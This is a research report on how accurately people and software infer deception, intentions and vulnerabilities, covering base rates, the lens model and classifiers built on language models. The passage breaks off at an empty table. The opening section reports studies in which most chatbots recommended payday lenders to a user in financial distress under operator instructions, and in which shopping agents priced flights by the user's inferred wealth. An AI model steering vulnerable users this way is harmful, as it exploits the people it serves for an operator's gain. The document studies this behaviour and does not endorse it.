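# How well machines infer human intentions, commitments and vulnerabilities, and how that can be used to manipulate

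## What is inferred and how accuracy is measured

AI systems guess at things about people that they cannot observe, such as whether someone is lying, what they want, whether they will keep their word and how badly off they are. They base these guesses on cues, which are observable signs such as words, actions or expressions. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works from what a person types. Other systems work from video of a face, a recording of a voice or a history of purchases. People make the same kind of guess about one another all day. Whoever acts on a guess can use it to help the person or to take advantage of them.

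If a customer tells a company's assistant that money is tight, the assistant could use this to find the cheapest suitable option or to sell an expensive loan to someone with few alternatives. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested a situation close to the second. A user in serious financial trouble asked for advice from a model that had standing instructions from its operator (the business that deploys it) to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Nine of the ten models recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so 0–1% of the time. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the test on other models. Two OpenAI models named a lender in all 200 trials, and ten open-weight models (ones that anybody can download) did so in 958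 of 1,000. These counts were based on keywords, so they can include occasional warnings against a lender, but a hand check of 30 replies put the overcount below 2%.

The user in that test described the trouble outright, so the models had little to infer. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) made the inference harder. It set up thirteen models as shopping agents for invented users and, in some conditions, left them to work out each user's wealth from an email inbox. Across the experiment, access to personal information lowered the average price of the flights recommended to poorer users by $51 and raised it by $85 for wealthier ones. The paper concedes that it is hard to say who was worse off, since a wealthy traveller may well want the better seat. The case is clearer when users asked for the cheapest flight, because Gemini 2.5 Flash then recommended flights averaging $128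 to poorer users and $336 to wealthier ones.

Persuasion is any communication aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason. Either can rely on correct or mistaken inferences about the person, so the accuracy of those inferences must be measured separately.

### Four targets and their ground truth

To score a system's guess, researchers need ground truth, which is independent knowledge of the correct answer. How easily they can get it depends greatly on what the system is guessing.

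Inferring **truthfulness** means judging whether a speaker believes what they are saying. Checking the facts is not enough, because an honest person can be wrong. Researchers need to know what the speaker knew, and the most reliable way is to control it, for instance by having participants describe an object in front of them or commit a mock crime. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports on software that looks for lies in text, and only 12.46% had ground truth that could be checked in this way. In another 38%, researchers mostly told participants to lie or be honest and trusted them to comply, although people work real memories into invented stories and invented details into honest ones. In about a quarter, researchers inferred whether the speaker was lying from a court's decision or from human raters'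 impressions. When the answers come from raters, the software's score depends on how well it reproduces their guesses, including their errors.

An **intention** is what a person plans or is trying to do, whether or not they say so. It can't be observed directly, which is why *Artificial Behavior Intelligence* (2025) describes results on intention recognition as difficult to measure or trust. Test designers avoid this problem by writing scenarios in which they decide the intention themselves. *CogToM* (2026), a test of theory of mind (the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others), includes scenes in which someone tries to do something and fails, and asks what they meant to do. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) uses pairs of messages in which the sender presents, for example, a birdhouse they have built. Both messages end the same way, but an earlier sentence expresses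 pride in the work in one and asks for blunt criticism in the other. Only that sentence shows whether the sender wants recognition or an evaluation. The correct answer is certain only because the sender is fictional. Researchers studying real people have to ask them what they intend, and rely on them to know their intentions and report them honestly.

A **commitment** is a promise or undertaking that a person may keep or break, and **resolve** is how long, or at what cost, a person will hold to a position before giving way. The ground truth for both is the person's later behaviour, such as whether they repay a loan by the due date. This evidence has two gaps, even though these targets look the easiest to score. If a lender rejects everyone its model expects to default, nobody learns which of them would have repaid. And an observer sees the limit of someone's resolve only if the pressure continues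 until they give way. If the other side concedes first, the observer learns only that the person would have held out at least that long.

A **vulnerability** is a condition, such as distress or lack of money, that makes a person easier to influence against their interests. Bank records can show that someone is short of money, but to measure distress, researchers usually ask the person. Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, gave ten language models the private Instagram messages of 80 adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and had the models predict the adolescents' answers to eight questionnaires. The models did better on experiences that leave a trace in messages, such as bad treatment by peers, than on whether the adolescents felt supported. They often took a kind message as evidence that its recipient felt supported, when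 the recipient's own answers indicated otherwise. Questionnaires are the right standard for feelings, but testing whether a feeling makes a particular person easier to influence requires an experiment on influence. A model that detects distress well may still be unable to identify who would give in to a sales pitch.

### Accuracy, error rates and thresholds

Accuracy is the share of judgments that are correct. When two outcomes are equally common, guessing gives 50%. A single figure combines errors on lies with errors on truths. For example, a judge who believes every statement will be right about all the truths and wrong about all the lies. This judge scores 50% if half the statements are lies and 95% if one in twenty is, despite having no ability to detect lies. *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* therefore recommends reporting accuracy on lies and truths separately.

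The accuracy of a lie-detection test can be described by two rates. The true positive rate is the share of liars the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of truth-tellers it flags. Most systems produce a score and flag anyone who scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, give an example from Criterion-Based Content Analysis, a widely used checklist for judging statements. Even on a generous estimate of how well the checklist works, a threshold that catches 95% of lies also flags 75% of true statements, and one that flags only 1% of true statements catches fewer than 9% of lies.

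AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarises performance over all possible thresholds. It is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case (a liar, say) a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. AUC is useful for comparing two systems, but it doesn't show how either performs at a particular threshold. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives the example of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than the evidence supports for the polygraph. At one threshold, the test flags 8 of the spies along with 1,598 loyal employees. At a stricter one, it flags only 39 loyal employees and classifies more than 99.5% of all employees correctly, but it misses 8 of the 10 spies.

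### The base rate

The spies are hard to find mainly because there are so few of them. The base rate, or how common the target is in the group tested, largely determines the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that are flagged correctly. Anyone deciding what to do about a flagged person needs to know this share, which cannot be calculated from accuracy alone.

Loconte and colleagues found a pooled accuracy of 74.4% for software that detects lies in text. As a simplified example, a test that correctly identifies 74.4% of liars and 74.4% of truth-tellers could be given to 1,000 people, 50 of whom are lying.

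- Of the 50 liars, it flags 0.744 × 50, or about 37, and misses 13.
- Of the 950 truth-tellers, it wrongly flags 0.256 × 950, or about 243.
- That makes 280 flags, of which 37 are correct: about 13%.

So roughly seven out of eight flagged people are honest. If 500 of the 1,000 were lying instead, the same test would flag 372 liars and 128 truth-tellers, and 74.4% of its flags would be correct.

The general formula, with *b* for the base rate, is:

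positive predictive value = (true positive rate × *b*) / (true positive rate × *b* + false positive rate × (1 − *b*))

| Liars per 1,000 people | Liars flagged | Truth-tellers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 372 | 128 | 74% |
| 250 | 186 | 192 | 49% |
| 50 | 37 | 243 | 13% |
| 10 | 7 | 253 | 3% |

A flag from this test multiplies the odds that someone is lying by 0.744/0.256, or about 2.9. Even odds become nearly three to one, and odds of 1 to 19 become about 1 to 6.5. A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than a quarter of the people tested are lying.

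A flag still carries some information at the low base rate, since it raises the chance of a lie from 5% to 13%. Whether that is useful depends on how the flag is acted on. The same arithmetic applies if the 50 people are customers in desperate need of money and the flag is meant to identify them. An assistant that responds to the flag by mentioning free debt advice does little harm to the 243 people it has misjudged. Offering a payday loan instead does more harm, both to them and to the people it has flagged correctly.

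The example is close to a real system. iBorderCtrl was an EU-funded project to screen travellers for deception from small facial movements. Its developers reported that it correctly classified 73.66% of deceptive and 75.55% of truthful cases. Using these results, Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019) calculate in *The politics of deceptive borders* that if 5% of travellers lie, 13.69% of the travellers it flags would be lying.

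### Why a laboratory score may not carry over

Most experiments use about as many lies as truths, and the table shows how much more reliable this makes a flag look. Experiments can also make human judges look more accurate. Brennen and Magnussen point out that participants who see many statements can adjust to that set, learning for instance what counts as a short account within it. A police officer usually has one statement and nothing to compare it with. Software has difficulty when one class is much larger than the other. In the analysis by Loconte and colleagues, when 90% of the statements fell into one class, predicted accuracy averaged 83.6%, below the 90% that would come from always guessing the more common class.

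Laboratory studies also mostly use lies that an experimenter told participants to tell. *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful than Truth-Telling?* notes that letting participants choose whether to lie brings in a different distortion, because perhaps only the skilled liars will choose to. The stakes are also low. The National Research Council found that in polygraph studies using mock crimes, the consequences of lying almost never resembled the real ones. Field studies have real stakes but often lack an independent way to establish who lied. The Council expected both laboratory and field studies to overstate accuracy.

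How much the instructions and the low stakes matter is still disputed. *Detecting Lies via a Theme-Selection Strategy* cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) which found that lies were about equally detectable across different situations, but it also notes that generalising is difficult where stakes play a part. The base-rate problem remains either way, because it follows from arithmetic.

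Accuracy depends partly on how closely the test data resemble the training data, and researchers can measure this effect by removing the resemblance. Loconte and colleagues found that testing a model on a different dataset lowered its predicted accuracy by about 4.7 percentage points on average. The drop can be much larger. The iBorderCtrl developers filmed 32 people playing truthful or deceptive roles. Their system was right about 95% of the time when clips of the same person appeared in both the training and the test data, but only about 75% of the time on people new to it. The 75% figure is an average over only nine pairs of people. Accuracy on the deceptive member of the pair was 100% in five pairs and 10% in another, so the average is a poor guide to how the system would do with an individual traveller.

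## How well people detect lies

Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on how well people detect lies without special equipment, and the results are a natural baseline for lie-detecting software. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged statements from 4,435 speakers. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly classified 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

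In a typical experiment, about 40 people watch 16 strangers each make a statement lasting around a minute, and immediately judge whether each stranger is lying. Usually half of the strangers are lying. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges had training, knew the speaker or could use an aid such as a polygraph. The 54% accuracy figure therefore applies only to quick judgments of strangers by people without training or aids.

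Bond and DePaulo estimated that average accuracy varies little between studies, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points after allowing for chance. One group of judges averaged 73% and another 31%, but small groups can produce such extremes by chance. Judges scored 50.5% with silent video, 53% with sound alone and 54% with both, so hearing the speaker matters more than seeing them. In direct comparisons, some earlier exposure to the speaker raised accuracy from about 52% to 56%. Speakers with a strong motive to be believed looked less honest whether or not they were lying.

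People are consistently slightly better than chance at detecting lies. By the statistical measure Bond and DePaulo use, this advantage is larger than most effects in social psychology, but it is far too small to rely on in a single case.

### Professionals, individuals and confidence

People whose jobs expose them to lies are no better than others at detecting them. Bond and DePaulo's data cover 2,842 such professionals, including police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors. In 20 comparisons where they judged the same statements as other people, they were no more accurate. Across the wider set of studies they were a little more sceptical, believing 52% of statements, compared with 56% for other people.

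There is also little evidence that some people are especially good at detecting lies. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) cites a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo in which individuals barely differed in this ability, so someone who does very well on one short test has probably been lucky.

People who feel certain about whether someone is lying are hardly more likely to be right than people who have doubts. *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997) combined 18 samples and found a correlation of 0.04 between judges' confidence and their accuracy, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation. Judges were more confident when they thought a statement was true and when they had a closer relationship with the speaker.

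### Wrong cues or weak cues

Psychologists have offered two explanations for these results. One is that people look for the wrong signs. Hartwig and Bond describe a survey of 58 countries that found avoiding eye contact was the most commonly named sign of lying in 51 of them. But liars make about as much eye contact as honest people. *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) lists the pooled difference from 32 studies as 0.01 standard deviations.

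People may detect lies poorly because they look for the wrong cues, in which case teaching them the right ones should help. The other explanation is that lying leaves few, weak cues, so an observer can know all of them and still do badly.

Hartwig and Bond tested the explanations against each other with the **lens model**, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to describe how people judge things they can't observe directly. A doctor judging whether a patient has cancer, for instance, must rely on symptoms that are only loosely related to the disease. For each cue, the model separates how closely it goes with the hidden fact from how closely it goes with the observer's judgment. The amount of detail in a statement has a correlation of −0.20 with lying and −0.37 with being judged a liar. Less detailed statements are thus more likely to be lies, and people judge them that way, but they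 give detail more weight than it deserves.

Hartwig and Bond first worked out which cues people use to judge whether someone is lying. They correlated speakers' behaviour with the judgments people made about them, since what people say about their own reasoning may be wrong. The analysis covered 66 cues and 153 groups of speakers, and it showed that people's accounts were wrong. Eye contact had a correlation of only −0.15 with being judged a liar. Seeming incompetent (0.59), seeming ambivalent (0.49) and telling an implausible story were all much more strongly correlated with it.

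For 57 cues, there was enough evidence to compare how strongly each one correlated with judgments that someone was lying and with actual lying. The two sets of correlations were themselves correlated at 0.59. In 25 samples where researchers had measured both for the same speakers, the figure was 0.72. So people give more weight to the more informative cues, but they overestimate how strongly those cues are related to lying. Ignoring direction, the average cue had a correlation of 0.25 with judgments and 0.09 with lying.

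People don't judge on one cue at a time, however, so the last step considered cues in combination. Under a simplifying assumption, the lens model expresses accuracy as a product:

accuracy = (how well cues predict lying) × (how well cues predict judgments) × (how well the two predictions match)

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

Accuracy here is the correlation between judgments and the truth, so 0.21 doesn't mean 21% correct. The first term limits what anyone could learn from the cues. The second is lower if people use cues inconsistently, and the third is lower if they use the wrong ones. Hartwig and Bond compared the results with a review of 249 lens-model studies of other kinds of judgment.

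| | Judging lies | Other judgments |
|---|---|---|
| How well cues predict the truth | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| How well cues predict judgments | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Match between the two predictions | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 0.21 | 0.56 |

The big difference is in the first row. If people chose and weighted their cues perfectly but remained as inconsistent as they are, their accuracy by the formula would be 0.36 × 0.63, or about 0.23, barely above the present 0.21. If they were also perfectly consistent, it would be 0.36, still well below people's accuracy in other areas.

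The weakest part of this argument is the match of 0.93. Hartwig and Bond could not measure it in individual studies, so they divided the average accuracy by the other two averages, which come from different sets of studies. They also assumed that what the cues don't explain about lying is unrelated to what they don't explain about people's judgments. When they relaxed this assumption, using figures from other fields, the match fell to between 0.73 and 0.86. At those values, reliance on the wrong cues could account for more of people's errors than at 0.93, but the weakness of the cues still limits accuracy the most.

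It also explains why training has improved lie detection so little. Hartwig and Bond describe an experiment in which people improved slightly whether they learned real cues to deception or bogus ones, perhaps because any training makes people try harder.

### Even the weak cues may be exaggerated

Published estimates of how much liars differ from honest people have shrunk as evidence has built up. Levine's tables show this for vocal pitch and pupil dilation, the only two cues that held up in every meta-analysis that examined them. The estimated difference in vocal pitch fell from 2.26 standard deviations in 1981 to 0.21 in 2003, and the difference in pupil dilation fell from 1.49 to 0.39.

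Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, used computer simulations to examine how published research could exaggerate the effects of cues to deception. A small study may estimate an effect as much too large or much too small. If journals prefer striking results, the studies that overestimate the effect get published and the others tend not to be. The average of the published studies will then be too high, especially when there are only a few of them. Luke concluded that many of the reported effects may be greatly inflated, and that the existing literature contains too little information to determine whether any particular cue is real or a false positive.

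Two promising methods of detecting lies failed when researchers tested them again. *The first direct replication on using verbal credibility assessment* (Kleinberg, Warmelink and colleagues, 2018) followed up a finding that people mention more specific times when they are honest about their plans than when they lie about them. It used nearly the same procedure and materials and found no difference. Higher stakes don't guarantee better cues, either. Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues had studied appeals by people, some of whom were murderers, and found that a combination of facial expressions and word choice predicted truthfulness with 90% accuracy. According to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*, the combination failed when ten Brinke tested it on new cases.

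If Luke is right, the 0.36 in Hartwig and Bond's formula is probably too high, which strengthens their case that people detect lies poorly because the cues are weak. It would also be a reason for caution about any particular cue, including the amount of detail.

### Why people mostly believe one another

The judges in these experiments caught fewer than half the lies, partly because of **truth bias**, the tendency to judge more statements true than the evidence warrants. Bond and DePaulo's judges believed about 56% of statements, and 65% when they were talking to the speaker. These numbers may understate how trusting people are, because the experimenter had asked the judges to consider whether each statement was a lie, which people seldom do in ordinary conversation.

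According to Timothy Levine's **truth-default theory**, people presume that others are honest and don't stop to weigh each statement. They consider deception only when something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to lie or a conflict with what they already know. On this account, the presumption is sensible because people generally tell the truth unless they have a reason not to. A listener who believes them will usually be right and saves the effort of checking everything, but will occasionally believe a lie.

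Bond and DePaulo prefer a different explanation for why judges hesitate to call a statement a lie. They argue that people excuse their own lies but regard other people's as serious moral failings, so calling someone a liar is a grave accusation. People also expect liars to look tormented, and most don't. The explanations are compatible, since a listener could generally presume honesty and still be reluctant to accuse someone once suspicious.

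Because of truth bias, people's accuracy depends on how often they are lied to. From their pooled figures, Bond and DePaulo expect people to judge about 60% of statements correctly when almost everyone is honest and 48% when almost everyone is lying. A listener who believed everything would do far better than 60% among mostly honest people, so an experiment with equal numbers of lies and truths penalises a habit that works well in most of life.

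Of the 384 groups of judges in Bond and DePaulo's data, 343 saw equal numbers of truths and lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses these data using truth-default theory. It focuses on truth bias, the implications of nearly always using a 50–50 split, and the "veracity effect", which is people's greater accuracy on truths than on lies. On this view, the overall accuracy of 54% is partly a product of how researchers design their experiments, and the separate figures for truths and lies are more useful.

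Being more suspicious would not solve the problem, because across studies, groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more truths. The estimates of 60% and 48% assume that people are equally trusting in every situation, which Bond and DePaulo doubt. Listeners have some idea of where to expect lies, but liars have an incentive to look for people who aren't expecting any. Trusting by default therefore does the most harm in the encounters a fraudster would choose.

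### Ways to do better than 54%

Outside the laboratory, people rarely catch a lie by watching the liar. When researchers asked people how they had discovered a lie, the answers mostly involved physical evidence or information from somebody else, and the discovery often took days, weeks or months. Bond and DePaulo acknowledge that experiments leave all this out. The experiments also hide the speaker's motives and make everyone lie on instruction, including people who would normally refuse.

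Levine concludes that lie-catchers should judge what people say and the context they say it in, rather than their demeanour. Anderson (2015), in *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection*, reports his advice to do a little research and compare a person's answers with what can realistically be known. This avoids the limit in the lens model because the listener no longer has to rely only on cues the speaker happens to give off.

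An interviewer can also use known facts to produce a cue. In an experiment that Hartwig and Bond describe, all the participants touched a briefcase, and some then stole a wallet from it. When the interviewer began by revealing that their fingerprints were on the briefcase, guilty and innocent participants both gave plausible explanations, such as having moved it to look for something, and observers couldn't tell the two groups apart. When the interviewer didn't mention the fingerprints and asked whether they had seen or touched a briefcase, many of the guilty denied being near it, which contradicted the evidence. The method works only if the interviewer has such evidence and the suspect doesn't know about it.

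Other methods try to make lying harder. Inventing a story may take more mental effort than remembering one, so an interviewer can add to that effort by asking for events in reverse order. In one experiment, this increased the differences between liars and truth-tellers, and observers judged them more accurately. *Assessing lying about opinions* (Vrij, 2026) examines a "devil's advocate" technique, in which the interviewer asks for a person's view and then for arguments against it. An honest person gives their real view in the first answer and a liar gives it in the second, so the interviewer can compare the two.

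Making lying harder seems to improve detection only modestly overall. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, cite a meta-analysis that put accuracy with this approach at 60%, or 55% after correcting for publication bias. The corrected figure is hardly different from accuracy with unaided judgment.

### Relying on a single cue

Verschuere and colleagues proposed a much simpler method, the "use-the-best" rule, in which people judge how detailed a statement is and ignore everything else. They tested this rule, or a version based on checkable details, in nine studies.

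In the second and third studies, which the researchers analysed together, people read alibis from students who had either walked around campus or stolen an exam as part of a staged crime. Some raters judged honesty in any way they liked, while others rated only how detailed or only how checkable the account was. The researchers averaged the ratings for each alibi and used a cut-off to sort lies from truths. The single-cue ratings classified 65–70% of the alibis correctly, and the free judgments 50–52%. The researchers set the cut-off with one group of raters and tested it with another, but both groups rated the same 64 alibis, so this doesn't show that the cut-off would work on new ones. The second study alone did not find the predicted difference between the methods, which the researchers attributed to its small size.

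These percentages describe pooled ratings. Individuals were less accurate when they made the decisions themselves. In the eighth study, people who judged only detail were 58.9% accurate, and those who judged detail and three other cues were 54.3% accurate. In the ninth study, people who judged only detail had an explicit rule for turning ratings into verdicts. They were 66.4% accurate, compared with 59.1% for those who judged all four cues.

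The most impressive result came from live interviews. Four interviewers questioned 44 people, rated each account from 0 to 10 for detail and accepted it as true if it scored six or more. They correctly judged 91% of the truth-tellers and 67% of the liars, or 79% overall. With so few interviewees, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 65% to 89%. The study also had no comparison group of interviewers using their own judgment, so it is unclear how much of the success was due to the rule. Bond and DePaulo had warned in 2006 that researchers occasionally report accuracy of 70% or so, usually from a small number of statements, and that chance is the most likely explanation. The live interviews need to be repeated on a larger scale to rule out chance.

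Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the last two studies with 549 participants. The ninth study replicated but the eighth did not. People who judged detail alone, with no explicit rule, scored 62.4%, slightly below the 64.2% of those who used four cues, and the data favoured "no improvement" by about 17 to 1. This suggests that ignoring the other cues is not enough, and that much of the benefit comes from having a fixed rule for reaching a verdict. That would fit the lens model, where inconsistency is the second-largest constraint on accuracy.

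The material also favoured the method, because a rule based on detail works well when liars give much less of it. In the fourth study, which used interview transcripts, the true accounts were more detailed than the false ones by 0.96 standard deviations, compared with an average of 0.30 across 24 studies in Levine's table. Yet people judging the same transcripts freely did no better than chance, failing to use a strong cue that was available to them. This suggests that weak cues are not the only reason people detect lies poorly.

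Verschuere and colleagues limit their claim to accounts of past events by people who, if honest, are willing and able to give details. The rule would tend to misjudge honest people with poor memories. The liars in these studies had been told to lie, and Verschuere and colleagues expect that people with more at stake would be more likely to add detail to make their stories convincing.

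## How well machines detect lies

The experiments with a single cue suggest that people benefit from a fixed rule for reaching a verdict. Software always has such a rule, and it can also combine hundreds of cues and weigh them the same way every time. Most of the research is on software that analyses written statements or transcripts of speech.

### How a text classifier works

A text classifier sorts texts into categories, in this case truthful and deceptive. To build one, researchers first collect and label statements of both kinds. They might ask some people to review a hotel they have stayed in and others to review one they have never visited.

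A computer then converts each text into numbers. The oldest approach counts features that psychologists have linked to lying. LIWC, a widely used program, calculates the percentage of words in each of more than 100 categories, such as references to oneself or words about time. Another approach records how often each word occurs. Since about 2015, researchers have increasingly used embeddings, long lists of numbers produced by a neural network. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

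During training, an algorithm finds the weights for these numbers that best separate the labelled lies from the labelled truths. If the honest reviews mention more places, for example, mentioning places will raise a new review's truthfulness score. The algorithm uses any difference between the two groups of texts, even one unrelated to lying. The finished classifier applies the same weights to each new statement and labels it a lie or a truth depending on which side of a threshold its score falls.

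Researchers then test the classifier on statements they left out of training. In the most common method, cross-validation, they divide the collection into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has served as the test. The test statements are new to the classifier but come from the same sort of people doing the same task, so a separate dataset makes a harder test. Loconte and colleagues found that researchers had used one for only 24% of the 6,136 classifiers in their review.

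### An average of 74%, and perhaps a ceiling

This review by Loconte and colleagues, published in October 2026, covers 25 years of research. Across 3,653 classifiers in 161 of the 289 reports, the pooled accuracy was 74.4%, with an uncertainty range of 71.2% to 77.4%. That is well above the 54% for unaided people, and both figures assume about as many lies as truths. But the comparison favours the software, because it usually learns from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples of the task, while the people had none.

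Individual results vary much more than the range around the average suggests. Sampling error explains less than 1% of the variation, and the rest comes from differences between datasets and between reports. The average is therefore a poor predictor of how any particular classifier will perform.

Loconte and colleagues infer a ceiling of about 70–75% on the accuracy of detecting lies from words, because unrelated methods all seem to level off in that range. They cite averages of 70% for checklists that people apply by hand, such as Criteria-Based Content Analysis, and 71% for interviews that make lying mentally harder. Earlier software that looked at word categories one at a time was only about 55% accurate, so combining cues helps. But two decades of progress in language technology have not raised average accuracy above what careful manual coding is supposed to achieve.

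The methods agree less closely than they appear to. The mentally demanding interviews were no more than 60% accurate in the meta-analysis that Verschuere and colleagues cite. Loconte and colleagues note that researchers often validated the manual methods on small samples, using the same statements to set the decision rule and to test it, which inflates accuracy. An average is also lower than what the strongest classifiers achieve, because it includes weak ones. To establish an upper limit on accuracy, researchers would have to show that the best classifiers level off at the same point when tested on verified lies from new sources.

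On one dataset of real and invented stories about people's lives, three years of newer models brought no visible gain in accuracy at telling the two apart. Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023), in *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, trained Google's FLAN-T5 on the task, and it was 80.6% accurate. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, used the same dataset to train ModernBERT, a newer design, which reached 78%. They report that the other models they considered did about as well.

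It is less clear why accuracy has levelled off. The lens-model analysis suggests that liars' words barely differ from honest people's, in which case better software would have little to detect. Loconte and colleagues attribute the plateau more to research methods. They recommend building a large shared collection of lies in many languages and settings and training a general model on it. If that model's accuracy also stayed at 75%, the case for a ceiling would be much stronger.

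### How the data affect the score

In the meta-analysis, accuracy depended more on the data than on the algorithm. The comparisons below hold the other recorded features of the studies constant.

Unreliable labels for which statements are lies can raise or lower a detector's measured accuracy. When researchers told people to lie or be honest but could not check individual statements, accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher than with verifiable statements. Loconte and colleagues suggest that the instructions may make the two groups easier to tell apart than real lying would. Accuracy was 5.2 points lower when researchers inferred the labels from something like a court's decision, presumably because some of those labels are wrong.

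For labels based on human impressions, the estimated accuracy was 12.8%, far below guessing. This figure can't be taken literally, and Loconte and colleagues advise caution, because nearly all such labels came from material that researchers had collected from websites, so the effect of the labels could not be separated from the effect of the source.

The estimate was also much higher for online experiments (80.5%) than for in-person ones (62.0%), although the in-person figure is very uncertain (45% to 76%). Online studies are usually bigger, which gives the algorithm more to learn from. The in-person figure matters more to an interviewer or a border guard, and it is not far above what people manage unaided.

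Some classifiers may have learned to recognise something other than lying. Fake reviews are the subject of 42% of the reports, and 74 of the 289 used collections of hotel reviews in which the genuine reviews came from the travel site TripAdvisor and the fakes were written by paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. These collections have a known flaw, which is that a classifier can score well by telling the two groups of writers apart.

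This may be one reason accuracy falls on a different dataset. The average drop is only 4.7 points, but Loconte and colleagues cite studies in which classifiers' accuracy fell to chance when the kind of lie changed.

### Why language models have not raised the average

To detect lies with a language model, researchers can fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled statements, or ask it whether a statement is true. The meta-analysis separates older language models such as BERT, which researchers usually fine-tune, from large language models, which they have mostly just asked. The older models were 3.5 points more accurate than simple statistical methods such as logistic regression, while the large language models were 1.2 points less accurate than those methods.

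The result for large language models comes from 511 classifiers in only 12 reports. Loconte and colleagues searched work published up to the end of 2025, and they name FLAN-T5, Llama-2 and GPT-4.5 as examples. Their finding is therefore little evidence about the models of late 2026. It does show that, by the end of 2025, general language ability had not made models good at detecting lies without specific training.

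*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) tested how well open and commercial models detect lies on three datasets. Fine-tuned models gave the best results on text. Asking a model to explain its reasoning did not reliably improve results compared with asking only for a verdict.

Fine-tuning helps more with some texts than with others. In the 2023 study by Loconte, Russo and colleagues, a simple classifier based on word counts was 58% accurate on stories from people's lives, which averaged 255 words, while fine-tuned FLAN-T5 was 81% accurate. On statements about future plans, which averaged 50 words, the simple classifier was 67% accurate and FLAN-T5 was 72% accurate.

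### Lies about future plans

Most of this research is about the past or people's opinions. Only three of the 289 reports in the meta-analysis were about future intentions and promises, although these are what a lender, employer or negotiator most wants to know about. Someone lying about a plan claims an intention they don't have. There is no event to remember, so cues based on memory may not apply.

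Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere built the main dataset, which contains 1,640 statements about activities people really planned or only pretended to plan. Loconte, Russo and colleagues report that Kleinberg and Verschuere's two classifiers were 69% accurate using LIWC categories and 64% using parts of speech. They then fine-tuned FLAN-T5 on the same statements, and separately on opinions and on life stories. They also trained the model on two of the three kinds of statement and tested it on the third.

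| Tested on | Trained on the same kind of statement | Trained on the other two kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 82.6% | 49.4% |
| Life stories | 80.6% | 54.2% |
| Future plans | 71.5% | 55.7% |

Plans were the hardest of the three kinds to judge, even with the right training, and they also showed the fewest differences in language between truth and lies. Without the right training, the model was hardly better than guessing on any of the three.

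The language of the statements shows why the training did not transfer. People describing real plans used more concrete words and gave more details of time and place, while people describing false plans used more words about reasoning and more often explained why they would do something. With opinions, honest people reasoned more and liars used more concrete words. A classifier trained on opinions to link concrete wording with lying will therefore tend to misjudge honest plans. When the researchers trained the model on all three kinds of statement together, it was 72.3% accurate on plans, so one model can learn several sets of cues if it has examples of each.

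Even these cues may not be dependable, since the difference in mentions of specific times disappeared in the replication by Kleinberg and colleagues.

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, collected a second dataset. They asked people to describe something they intended to do the following weekend and then, without having warned them, to write a convincing false statement about an activity they were not going to do. The liars earned £2 if a later participant believed them. From 1,536 of these statements, the researchers trained a version of BERT that was 66.9% accurate. People who judged the same kind of statement without help were 46.5% accurate, which is not reliably different from guessing.

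The classifier correctly identified 81% of the lies but only 53% of the truths, so an honest person had a 47% chance of being called a liar. If 50 of 1,000 people were lying about their plans, it would flag about 40 of them along with 447 honest people, so only 8% of the people it flagged would be lying.

Neither dataset shows whether people later did what they described. People can fail to carry out a sincere plan, and they may end up carrying out one they only pretended to have. These classifiers are designed to detect insincerity at the time of writing, so their scores should not be read as forecasts of what a person will do.

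### Simply asking a general model

Anyone can paste a message into a chatbot and ask whether the writer is lying. This needs no labelled examples, so it is the form of lie detection the public is most likely to use.

Early chatbots, from the period of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, judged messages truthful more often than people did. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024), people judged 59–64% of messages truthful, depending on the question, and the models judged 67–99% truthful.

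In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) tested whether reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, have less truth bias. They gave eight later models 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, and paired a reasoning model with an ordinary one from each of three companies. One version of the question was neutral, and another mentioned that the review might be deceptive.

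| Model | Neutral question: accuracy | Neutral question: judged true | Deception mentioned: accuracy | Deception mentioned: judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
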